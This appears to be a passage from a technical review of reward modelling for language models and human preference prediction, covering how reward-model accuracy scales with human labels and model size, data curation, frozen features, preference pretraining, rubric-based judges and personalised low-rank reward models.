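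Andrews and colleagues compare economic models with two flexible algorithms, neither of which is suited to extrapolation. A random forest averages the answers in its training data, so it cannot predict a value above the highest one it has seen. They also left the algorithms at their default settings, because tuning them within a group made transfer worse. When they trained on three groups instead of one, the gap between the economic models and the algorithms narrowed. The results are good evidence against training a random forest on one narrow experiment, but much weaker evidence about a network trained on many experiments or a hybrid such as BEAST-GB.

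Even a very large dataset can draw on a narrow group of people. CPC15 tested 446 people in laboratories at two Israeli universities, while choices13k comes from online workers. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines this problem for networks trained on gambling data. A network that predicts held-out gambles in choices13k may have learned both how people choose in general and how online workers in that one study behave.

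### Judging a robot by regret

In the delivery task from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. The two competing models assume that people judge its driving by total reward or by *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible driving. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward earned + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the van could still earn from that position if it made the best choices from then on.

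Suppose that each step costs 1 and the van is five steps from its destination. If we ignore the payment on arrival, V(start) is −5. If the van moves two steps closer, it earns −2 and V(end) is −3, so its regret is 0. If it moves two steps away, it also earns −2, but V(end) is −7, so its regret is 4. A model based on total reward predicts that people will choose each option half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the move toward the destination 98% of the time.

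The difference also affects what can be learned from comparisons. Under the total-reward assumption, comparing stretches of behaviour with the same number of steps can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1, because adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which stretch has the higher total. But a van that gets +1 per step should avoid its destination so that it can keep driving. Under the regret assumption, the two reward functions predict different preferences, so comparisons can distinguish them.

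The researchers taught people the rules of the task, including what each outcome was worth in dollars, and removed those who showed poor understanding. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. When both models used the true rewards and fitted only a scaling factor, log-loss on held-out comparisons was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

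They then divided the comparisons into equal parts and learned a separate reward function from each. With 18 to 91 comparisons per part, the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret version usually still earned slightly more. The difference was statistically significant for most part sizes, but not for the smallest, 18 comparisons.

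If anything, the test favored the total-reward model. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, the model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

Neither model is flexible in the way a large neural network is, so this comparison shows the value of the right structure rather than of structure in general. It also relies on a task with a few known reward features, where a computer can work out good behaviour from every square. The regret assumption would be less useful if people couldn't recognise the best behaviour, or in tasks where nobody could calculate it.

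### When words replace the numbers

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tests a case closer to language reward models. People choose between gambles described in words, such as one that is consistent but can't pay a surprisingly large amount. The descriptions don't give the exact prizes and probabilities that BEAST needs for its calculations. One method was to pretrain a model on 20,000 numerical gambles labelled by BEAST, then fine-tune it on the choices between descriptions. Models without any behavioural theory predicted these choices better than the theory-driven ones, the reverse of the result for numerical gambles.

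Flexible models can also transfer well if they learn from enough different tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models, and it generalises to new cover stories, altered tasks and new domains. The random forests in the study by Andrews and colleagues learned only from a single group. Centaur's results show that a flexible model can generalise across experiments, but not that it can do so from only a few hundred human decisions.

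## How much do language reward models gain from more human labels?

In the best-known learning curves, doubling the number of human comparisons raises a language reward model's pairwise accuracy by one to two percentage points. On one later dataset, the gain was almost five points. These figures are for new comparisons from the same source as the training data. Scores on outside benchmarks often don't improve with more labels, and in one large experiment, adding 12 million unchecked public labels to a small curated set brought no improvement.

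### Four early learning curves

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Held-out accuracy rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the comparisons and about 1.8 points with each doubling of the parameters. An eightfold increase in labels, from 8,000 to 64,000, therefore added only about 3.3 points.

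Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons of long answers with references for *WebGPT*, a system that answers questions by searching the web. They used about 16,000 for training and the rest for evaluation, and varied the share of the training comparisons and the size of the reward model. Doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by only 0.4, although the trend with size was noisier.

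Anthropic used the crowdworker comparisons behind its early assistant, a dataset known as HH-RLHF, to train seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model saw every comparison once, at a fixed learning rate, so its accuracy partway through training showed roughly what it could learn from that many labels. For the helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

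where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but Anthropic uses "log" for the natural logarithm in the related formulas. On that reading, doubling D adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about 1.0 point, and doubling P adds about 0.5. With base-10 logarithms, both gains would be less than half as large.

Meta collected human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. By the end, the total had doubled eight times from the first batch, to 1.4 million. Meta trained reward models of several sizes as the data grew. Larger models did better with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising at the end. But the later batches compared responses from newer, better chat models, and a growing share of the pairs were near-ties, so the trend in accuracy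 reflects changes in the kind of comparisons as well as their number.

| Data | Parameters | Comparisons | Gain per doubling of comparisons | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 160 million to 13 billion | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Web answers (2021) | Mainly 760 million to 175 billion | Up to about 16,000 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
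| Assistant helpfulness (2022) | 13 million to 52 billion | Up to about 90,000 | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Several sizes | 5,561 to 1.4 million | Still rising, no rate given | Larger is better, no rate given |

Zhang and colleagues' fully trained baseline, discussed in the section on simpler models, also gained about 1.0 point each time the number of labels doubled, while their frozen model gained nothing.

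*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers a wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels instead of people. It also measures the reward gained by optimising against the fitted models, so its curve isn't comparable with those in the table. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding new prompts, and more labels on the same prompts could help much less.

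### Why the curves disagree about data and model size

For Reddit summaries, doubling the model's size raised accuracy as much as collecting 3.1 times as many labels. For assistant helpfulness, it raised accuracy only as much as collecting 38% more labels, and for web answers, 17% more.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Anthropic also trained its own models on the Reddit summaries, and the results no longer followed a simple trend. Performance changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, perhaps because a model with about 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. A jump in accuracy there would raise the average gain per doubling in any experiment that covered the same range, including Stiennon and colleagues'.

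The experiments also covered different ranges of label counts and model sizes. In theory, the error due to variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the first few doublings should help most. The web-answer experiment had the fewest labels and gained the most from adding more. It also used mostly large models, which may have had less to gain from further growth. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's models started at only 13 million parameters and still gained little from each doubling in size.

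Accuracy gains also aren't directly comparable across test sets. Meta's final helpfulness reward model was right on 72.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 75.5% of OpenAI's summary comparisons, but on only 63.2% of Meta's own. On Meta's set, it was right on 80.7% of the pairs that people marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference, while Meta kept them. Accuracy has little room to rise on a test set full of near-ties, even if the model learns more.

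Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models, seven of them on the same 26 million preference pairs. The table shows their average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Pretrained model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 |
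| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 |

The gain from doubling a model's size differs between model families, so a figure from one family doesn't apply to another. The gain per doubling falls from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5 among the Qwen3 models, but rises from 3.0 points to 6.1 among the Llama models. At 8 billion parameters, the Qwen3 and Llama models differ by 6.5 points, which is more than the gain from doubling the size of a Qwen3 model twice.

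### More labels can leave an outside benchmark unchanged

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on growing shares of four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples each. The datasets were HH-RLHF, chatbot comparisons from the LMSYS arena, SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback. The reward models started from pretrained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. A language model labelled UltraFeedback, so the results for that dataset are not about human labels.

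On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the data than the smaller ones did. Anthropic's formula can't describe this pattern, because it gives every model size the same gain per doubling. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling.

Reward models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10% to 25% of the data. This is close to what the earlier curves predict, so it need not mean that most of the labels were redundant. A model that ends at 70% accuracy and gains 1.1 points per doubling of the labels would be at about 66.3% with a tenth of them, which is 95% of its final accuracy. Since guessing gives 50%, it would still lack 18% of its eventual improvement over chance.

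Shen and colleagues also tested the models on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. For most datasets and categories, more training data didn't improve the score and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. With the 7-billion-parameter chat model, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety at every sample size. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This was presumably on the safety questions, so it shows the value of labels that match the task but doesn't show that SafeRLHF is better in general.

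Some of the flat curves may be weak evidence about the data. Shen and colleagues note that most of their models were too weak on reasoning and the harder chat questions to show differences properly. A stronger model might have made better use of the same labels. The results for chat and safety are more informative. They suggest that developers should check whether new labels improve performance on the intended task, not only on held-out data from the same source.

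### Curating millions of public pairs

If labels from one source are too narrow, researchers can combine many sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, most of them without human labels. They tested quantity and quality on an early version with 16 million pairs.

Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs, more than seven doublings of the data, did not improve on a seed model trained on a filtered version of a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. With curated data, scores rose steadily as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the training set, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

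In the first stage of curation, people checked some of the pairs, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs that people had checked. The researchers repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. The second stage used no new human labels. To check the remaining pairs, the researchers trained a separate reward model only on human-verified data. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with that model and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. Adding some of the pairs that failed these checks, with their labels reversed, raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong by the standards of the benchmarks.

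To find out which parts of the process mattered, they ran two smaller experiments on the first round of curation.

| Who checked the additional pairs | Change in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Language models alone | +0.1 |
| People | +2.3 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| People who also saw notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
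| People who followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models to help | +3.2 |

Giving the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points compared with machine labelling without them. Direct human checking added more, but it costs much more per pair.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial, but in the second experiment most of the benefit came when people had guidance and could look up facts or have a language model run code. People who simply read the two responses and chose one added only 0.4 points, which could be due to the choice of pairs. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each of the three conditions, and reward models trained on those sets before this labelling already differed by up to 0.6 points. Several of the benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, where looking up facts and running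 code should help most. These checks might add much less on questions of taste.

We also can't estimate from these experiments what another million human labels would add, because machines produced or selected most of the curated data. The experiments show that the number of pairs poorly predicts a dataset's value when nobody has checked the labels.

### How many labels would five more points take?

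Suppose that a reward model trained on 64,000 comparisons has an accuracy of 70%, and its developers want 75%. At 1.1 points per doubling, they would need about 4.5 doublings (5/1.1), which is about 23 times as many labels, or 1.5 million. At the 1.8 points per doubling measured for web answers, they would need about 7 times as many, or 440,000. A difference of 0.7 points per doubling therefore changes the number of labels needed by a factor of more than three.

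The projection also assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of accuracy. That can't continue indefinitely, because disagreement between people puts a ceiling on accuracy. For the labellers who compared the Reddit summaries, the earlier calculation put this ceiling between 72% and 83%, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread across pairs. A more cautious projection assumes that each doubling closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to the ceiling. If the first doubling after 70% still adds 1.1 points, the requirements are as follows.

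| Ceiling on accuracy | Increase in labels needed to reach 75% | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 times | 1.5 million |
| 83% | 45 times | 2.9 million |
| 77% | 160 times | 10 million |
| 72% | Impossible | Impossible |

All four rows fit the same starting point and the same initial gain. A curve that covers only three doublings, like the one for Reddit summaries, may not show which row is right. The ceiling can also fall during a project, because near-ties become more common as the language model improves.

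Before buying more labels, developers can train reward models on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons they already have, and test each model on the task they care about. If going from half to all of the comparisons made no difference on that test, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help much. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report a similar test, comparing training on all of the data with training on 10% to 25% of it.

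## How can a very large pretrained model learn from few labels?

A very large pretrained model can learn from few labels because pretraining has already given it features that predict much of what people like, so training on the labels has to adjust only a small part of the model. Developers can take advantage of this by fitting a linear head to frozen features, by pretraining on cheap data that resembles preference labels, or by having a language model apply written criteria. These methods reduce variance, and their remaining errors come mostly from the pretrained model or the cheap data.

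### Why the number of parameters is misleading

By parameter count, a large network should learn nothing from tens of thousands of comparisons, yet in practice such networks do learn. The parameter count would matter only if the labels had to determine every weight. But training starts from weights that already work well on related tasks, and it usually changes them only slightly. For small changes,

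new score ≈ old score + sum of (change in each weight × slope of the score with respect to that weight)

This is linear in the weight changes, so the slopes act as features and the theory of linear rewards applies to those changes. Each comparison pushes the weights in one direction, so 40,000 comparisons can push the weights of a two-billion-parameter network in at most 40,000 independent directions. In all other directions, the weights stay close to their pretrained values whichever labels the developers collected, so these directions add almost no variance.

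Most of those 40,000 directions matter little too. The *effective dimension* measures how many directions the labels really determine. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, it is

effective dimension = sum over all directions of h / (h + λ)

where h is the total information that the labels give about a direction. A well-determined direction counts as almost 1 and a poorly determined one as almost 0. The effective dimension replaces k in the formula k/(2N) for the excess log-loss, as long as the true weights are about as large as the penalty assumes. In the earlier ridge example, 490 penalised weights had an effective dimension of 83. Small learning rates and a single pass through the data also keep a network's weights near their starting point, which has much the same effect as a penalty.

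For a starker example, suppose a network turns each response into 1,000 features. Responses differ a lot on 10 of these features and barely differ on the other 990. Each comparison gives 1 unit of information about the weight of each of the 10 features, and 0.0001 units about the weight of each of the others. The penalty λ is 10.

| Comparisons | Effective dimension | Excess log-loss | Excess log-loss if all 1,000 weights counted in full |
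|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 505 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

A network's effective dimension rises with the number of labels, because more labels let the network use finer distinctions. Unlike the sparse theory discussed earlier, this argument doesn't require most of the weights to be zero.

A low effective dimension helps only if the strong features capture what people care about. If a preference depends mostly on one of the 990 weak features, the model needs a large weight on that feature. With 1,000 comparisons, the penalty shrinks that weight to about 1% of its proper size, and the resulting bias makes the model miss the preference almost entirely.

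*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reduces the dimension directly. It represents each comparison by the difference between two lists of 1,024 numbers, keeps only the 20 directions along which these differences vary most, and fits linear rewards to those. Language models trained on the resulting preferences had similar win rates when the method kept 10 directions (11.0%), 20 (11.9%) or 30 (11.5%). These results are consistent with a low effective dimension but don't measure it. The paper doesn't report a result for all 1,024 directions, and its method also adds random noise to protect people's privacy, which is another reason to fit few weights.

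### A linear head on frozen features

The simplest way to keep the effective dimension low is to freeze the network and fit one weight per feature. Gao and Yang report that a linear model picked the preferred response in 66% of test comparisons from Anthropic's assistant data, compared with 62% for a GPT-2 reward model trained in full.

This comparison doesn't show that freezing is better, because better features could explain the entire difference. By default, the linear models use features from a recent network built to represent the meaning of whole texts, while GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019. The training set also had about 160,000 comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about learning from small label sets.

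A fair comparison of frozen and trained networks starts from the same pretrained network and uses the same labels for both. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with Gemma, and the frozen network scored 5 to 8 points lower. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* with Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read both images and text. With 15,000 curated pairs about images, training only the linear head gave an accuracy of about 50%, and training the whole network raised this to 61.3%.

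However, neither study made this comparison with fewer than 15,000 pairs. In theory, a frozen network is most likely to compare well with only a few hundred pairs, because variance is the larger problem there.

The kind of comparison also matters. Li and colleagues trained other heads without any human preference labels. The "preferred" response was a caption from the web, and the "rejected" one was usually a copy with a small error, such as a blue fence where the picture shows a red one. A simple program can make 22,000 such pairs in 10 seconds. A frozen head trained on these pairs did as well as a fully trained network and scored 3 to 4 points higher than a frozen head trained on the same number of curated pairs. This is probably because the two captions differ in little except one fact, which makes the relevant direction easier to find than when responses also differ in length, style and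 other content.

The head takes its input from an intermediate layer of the network rather than the last one, which added 5.8 points of accuracy in the four-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues chose the layer using a labelled benchmark, so the method depended on some labelled data. On two other benchmarks, which they did not use to choose the layer, the head on the 32-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 6.6 points on one and roughly matched it on the other.

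Their other experiments suggest that little of the remaining error comes from variance. Training on four times as many pairs changed benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points. They also trained heads with 540 combinations of settings. Every head was at least 99.5% accurate on pairs like those in its training data, and choosing the best one made almost no difference on the benchmark.

Bias was much larger. When the rejected captions came from a language model instead of small edits, the head scored 36% on the benchmark, well below chance, because it had learned to recognise differences in authorship, length and style. In another test, two heads trained on different kinds of edits had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at spotting captions that describe things not in the picture. The linear form also loses some of the network's ability. When Li and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter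 model to judge responses in words, it scored 64.6% on one benchmark, compared with 59.9% for the head.

### Pretraining on preference-like data

Developers can improve the features, instead of freezing them, before using any human labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* by training a reward model, POLAR, to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts.

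To create POLAR's training data, one language model continues the opening of a document twice and another continues it once. POLAR receives one of the first model's continuations as a *reference*, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains it to score the first model's other continuation above the second model's. The continuations came from 184 language models and training checkpoints. The 1.8-billion-parameter version of POLAR trained on about 0.94 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the 7-billion-parameter version on 3.6 trillion.

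To tell two language models apart, a reward model needs features that capture differences in style, accuracy and reasoning. People's preferences depend on many of the same differences, but pretraining doesn't teach POLAR which ones people like. To teach it this, Dou and colleagues used 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that paid staff ranked from best to worst. The best response served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst.

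The test has the same form. POLAR is given the top-ranked response to a question and has to choose between the second and third. The smaller version was right 66.3% of the time before the labelled stage and 74.0% afterwards.

Much of the 66.3% could come from having a good answer to compare with. A general-purpose text-similarity model from OpenAI scored 65.5% by picking the response closer to the reference. Dou and colleagues also trained some reward models without the preference pretraining, and others with neither the pretraining nor references. The last two columns of the table show the average score of an 8-billion-parameter language model on 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning with each reward model. Its average before reinforcement learning was 56.5.

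| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Language model's score, 1.8B | Language model's score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Labels and references | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Labels, references and preference pretraining | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The references account for most of the gain in accuracy. Preference pretraining added 1.4 points to the smaller model's accuracy and nothing to the larger one's. Its effect was clearer in reinforcement learning, where it raised the language model's score by 2 to 3 points. The pretraining may have taught POLAR to score kinds of responses that are rare in the accuracy test.

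The experiment doesn't test learning from few labels very directly, because POLAR used more than twice as many labelled examples as Stiennon and colleagues released for summaries. We would expect pretraining to help most when labels are scarce, as it did for the networks pretrained on BEAST's predictions of human gambles, but Dou and colleagues don't report results with fewer labels. They claim that POLAR needs far fewer labels than its rivals. In one table, they list Skywork-Reward-8B, an ordinary reward model, as using about 40 million labelled samples, but they also describe it as using 80,000 pairs. If the second figure is right, POLAR used nearly twice as many labelled examples as Skywork.

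The method also needs less labelling but more computing. Pretraining the larger version took 912 high-end graphics processors 175 hours, while training it on labelled data took 16 of them about half an hour. Performance on the pretraining task improves slowly with model size. In experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, each doubling in size lowered the loss by about 3%. That loss measures how well POLAR tells language models apart, so it doesn't directly predict how well POLAR will agree with people.

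WorldPM, which the Qwen group released in 2025, starts instead with preferences that people expressed on public forums for their own reasons, so nobody had to pay for those labels. According to Dou and colleagues, its 72-billion-parameter version was trained first on 15 million preference pairs from these forums and then on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled. However, what is popular on a forum may differ from what users want from an assistant.

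In the reinforcement learning experiments, language models trained with WorldPM scored 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than those trained with the best of the four ordinary reward models in the comparison. All four were smaller than WorldPM, with at most 27 billion parameters, so WorldPM's lead could come from its size as easily as from the forum data.

### Rewards written as criteria

A reward model can store preferences as written criteria instead of numerical weights. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) present Auto-Rubric, a method that uses preference labels to write a list of criteria, which a language model then applies to new responses.

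1. *Extract.* A language model reads a prompt, two responses and the recorded preference, and writes criteria that explain the choice.
2. *Check.* The model judges the pair again using these criteria. The criteria pass if they lead it to the response that people preferred.
3. *Revise.* If they fail, the model rewrites them and tries again, up to ten times.
4. *Select.* After each batch of ten pairs, the procedure keeps the criteria that add the most new content and drops those that repeat others.
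5. *Organise.* Once new batches stop adding much, the model arranges the remaining criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the user's requirements.

Applying the first draft of the criteria identified the preferred response in 86.1% of pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, the dataset of human comparisons described earlier. Revising the criteria raised this to 95.8%.

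For the selection step, another model turns each criterion into a list of numbers so that similar criteria have similar lists. The *coding rate* measures how much content a set of m criteria covers:

coding rate = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

Here the columns of E are the lists of numbers, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ε is a setting that Xie and colleagues fix at 0.5. If every list has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding a duplicate leaves it at 0.80. With two unrelated criteria in the set, duplicating either one lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. The procedure therefore has a natural stopping point, which it reached after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.

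The table shows how Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, performed as a judge with and without the criteria. On RewardBench 2, its answer for each case is the majority vote of ten judgments. The last two rows show the reward models of Liu, Zeng and colleagues, discussed in the previous section.

| Judge or reward model | Preference pairs used | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
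|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no criteria | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, example pairs in the prompt | 5 | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions written by experts | 0 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, learned criteria | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Reward model trained from Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Best reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Qwen3-8B with no criteria already had nearly the same average as the reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, so most of its ability to judge responses came from its earlier training. The 70 pairs added 2.8 points, enough to beat that reward model. Xie and colleagues describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data. The best trained reward model was still 6.3 points ahead.

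Learned criteria didn't always beat simpler instructions either. When the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 were the judges, the expert-written instructions scored higher on RewardBench 2, although the learned criteria had the higher average across all four benchmarks.

Unsuitable criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with none. The expert-written instructions lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the original RewardBench from 92.7% to 81.4%. Even the learned criteria lowered the same judge's accuracy on another benchmark, RM-Bench, from 87.7% to 83.2%. Developers should therefore test criteria on the judge that will use them and compare its accuracy with and without them.

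### Why written criteria have low variance and high bias

Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with different preference pairs. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.18 for repeated runs without criteria. A different sample of 70 labels would therefore have given almost the same accuracy.

The labels affect the judge only through a short text, and a language model tends to write similar text whichever pairs it reads. From most collections of good and bad answers, it will infer that answers should be accurate, clear and complete. The judge learned what makes an answer accurate in its earlier training, so it doesn't have to learn this from the 70 labels.

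The same restriction causes bias. Learned criteria raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench 2 only from 43.8% to 45.4%. The best trained reward model in the table, which started from a Llama model of the same size and generation, scored 86.5%. A list of criteria can't make a weak judge understand a difficult answer, whereas training on millions of pairs can change what a model is able to recognise. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the criteria added 10.3 points on safety questions but only 0.6 on mathematics, where a criterion such as "the answer should be correct" gives little help.

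More labels may not reduce this bias, because the procedure stops when new criteria resemble the old ones. Xie and colleagues interpret the early stop as evidence that a small set of principles governs human preferences. But the coding rate measures how different the criteria are from each other, not how well they predict people's choices, and the stopping point depends on ε. Plotting accuracy against the number of pairs would test this better.

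The check in the second step also can't detect a mistaken label. If someone clicked the wrong response, the model will try to produce criteria that justify that choice, and those criteria pass if they reproduce the wrong label. The selection step could even favour them, since a criterion that rewards a bad answer may differ from all the others.

There is some evidence that the criteria contain little about the particular people who gave the labels. When Xie and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with UltraFeedback pairs scored by GPT-4, Qwen3-8B averaged 84.4%, versus 84.6% with human labels. Either GPT-4's scores largely match human preferences on these benchmarks, or the criteria reflect the language model's own general standard for a good answer in both cases.

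The criteria also don't specify how to settle conflicts between them. One heading is for conciseness and another is for comprehensiveness, and the judge decides which matters more in each case. If the labelers strongly preferred short answers, 70 pairs might be enough to detect it, but no step in the procedure estimates how strong that preference is.

Developers could have the language model judge score each response under the five headings, then use the human labels to fit a weight to each heading, as in ordinary logistic regression. Fitting five weights to 70 comparisons would add only about 5/(2 × 70) = 0.036 to the log-loss.

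## Can a reward model be fitted to one person from a handful of comparisons?

Twenty comparisons from one person are enough to fit about five weights, but only if the features they multiply have already been learned from other people's labels. In simulations, reward models built this way often predict individual choices much better than a single model for everyone. In most tests with real people, the gains range from nothing to a few percentage points, and an error in released code casts doubt on the largest gain.

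### Sharing labels between people

Developers can try to predict one person's choices in three ways. They can use one reward model for everyone, which treats lasting disagreement between people as noise and stays biased for anyone with unusual tastes. They can fit a separate model to each person, which removes that bias but leaves each model with very few labels. Or they can use *partial pooling*, which starts from the population average and relies more on the person's own labels as they accumulate.

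Take a single weight, such as how much someone likes short answers. Suppose that it varies between people with variance τ², and that a person's comparisons give total information h about it. The best estimate is then

(h × own estimate + (1/τ²) × population average) / (h + 1/τ²)

This is the same as a ridge penalty that shrinks the weight towards the population average instead of zero. With 20 comparisons that each give 0.2 units of information, h is 4.

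| Estimate of the person's weight | Squared error if people differ a lot (τ² = 1) | Squared error if people differ little (τ² = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Own labels only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partial pooling | 0.20 | 0.07 |

When people differ little, ignoring a person's labels works better than relying on them alone. Partial pooling does best in both columns, but it requires data on many people to estimate how much they vary.

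A reward model with 4,096 features has 4,096 weights, which could reproduce even random labels on 20 comparisons. The k/(2N) approximation for the excess log-loss, where k is the number of weights and N is the number of comparisons, therefore does not hold in this case.

Five weights would add about 5/(2 × 20) = 0.125 nats. This is still a lot, roughly the extra loss from predicting 50% on pairs where the person would choose one response 75% of the time. If the shared model's mismatch with the person's tastes adds less loss than this, it will predict better than five freely fitted weights. A penalty that keeps the weights near the population average reduces this risk.

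### A shared basis of rewards

To replace thousands of weights with a few, low-rank reward models assume that each person's tastes combine a small number of shared ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward of person i as

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · A e(x, y)

Here e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 frozen features from a pretrained reward model, and A is a B × 4,096 matrix. Each row of A converts the features into one *basis reward*. The list wᵢ contains the person's B weights, which can't be negative and must sum to 1, so the person's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards.

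1. Developers collect comparisons from many people and record who gave each label.
2. They fit A and all of these people's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. They freeze A.
4. For each new person, they fit only the B weights, using that person's comparisons.

Suppose one basis reward favours detail and another favours brevity. A long answer scores 2 on detail and −1 on brevity, and a short answer scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the long answer a reward of 1.4 and the short one 0.2, so the model predicts that this person picks the long answer 77% of the time. With the weights reversed, the prediction is 23%. Because the weights sum to 1, only one of them has to be estimated. Twenty comparisons like this one would give the weight on detail a standard error of about 0.13.

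Two other groups proposed almost the same model in 2025. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call theirs PReF (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*), and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*). Both groups allow negative weights and train a neural network to produce the basis rewards.

Fitting a new person's weights is ordinary logistic regression. Learning the basis is harder because the basis and the weights are multiplied together, so training runs with different random starts can reach different solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues made their results more consistent by starting training from a factorisation of the table of people's choices, which has a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. This works only if several people judge the same pairs. That never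 happens in PRISM, so they used language models playing the role of users to supply the missing labels.

The training data must also record who gave each label. Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model to each new person, and the refitted model predicted no better than the unadapted one. Training on everyone's labels together probably loses the features that some people like and others dislike, because the opposing preferences cancel out.

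### Why the number of people matters

A basis can only describe tastes that appear among the people who trained it. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. With m raters who give n labels each, and m large, the bound is proportional to

√((V₁/n + V₂) / m)

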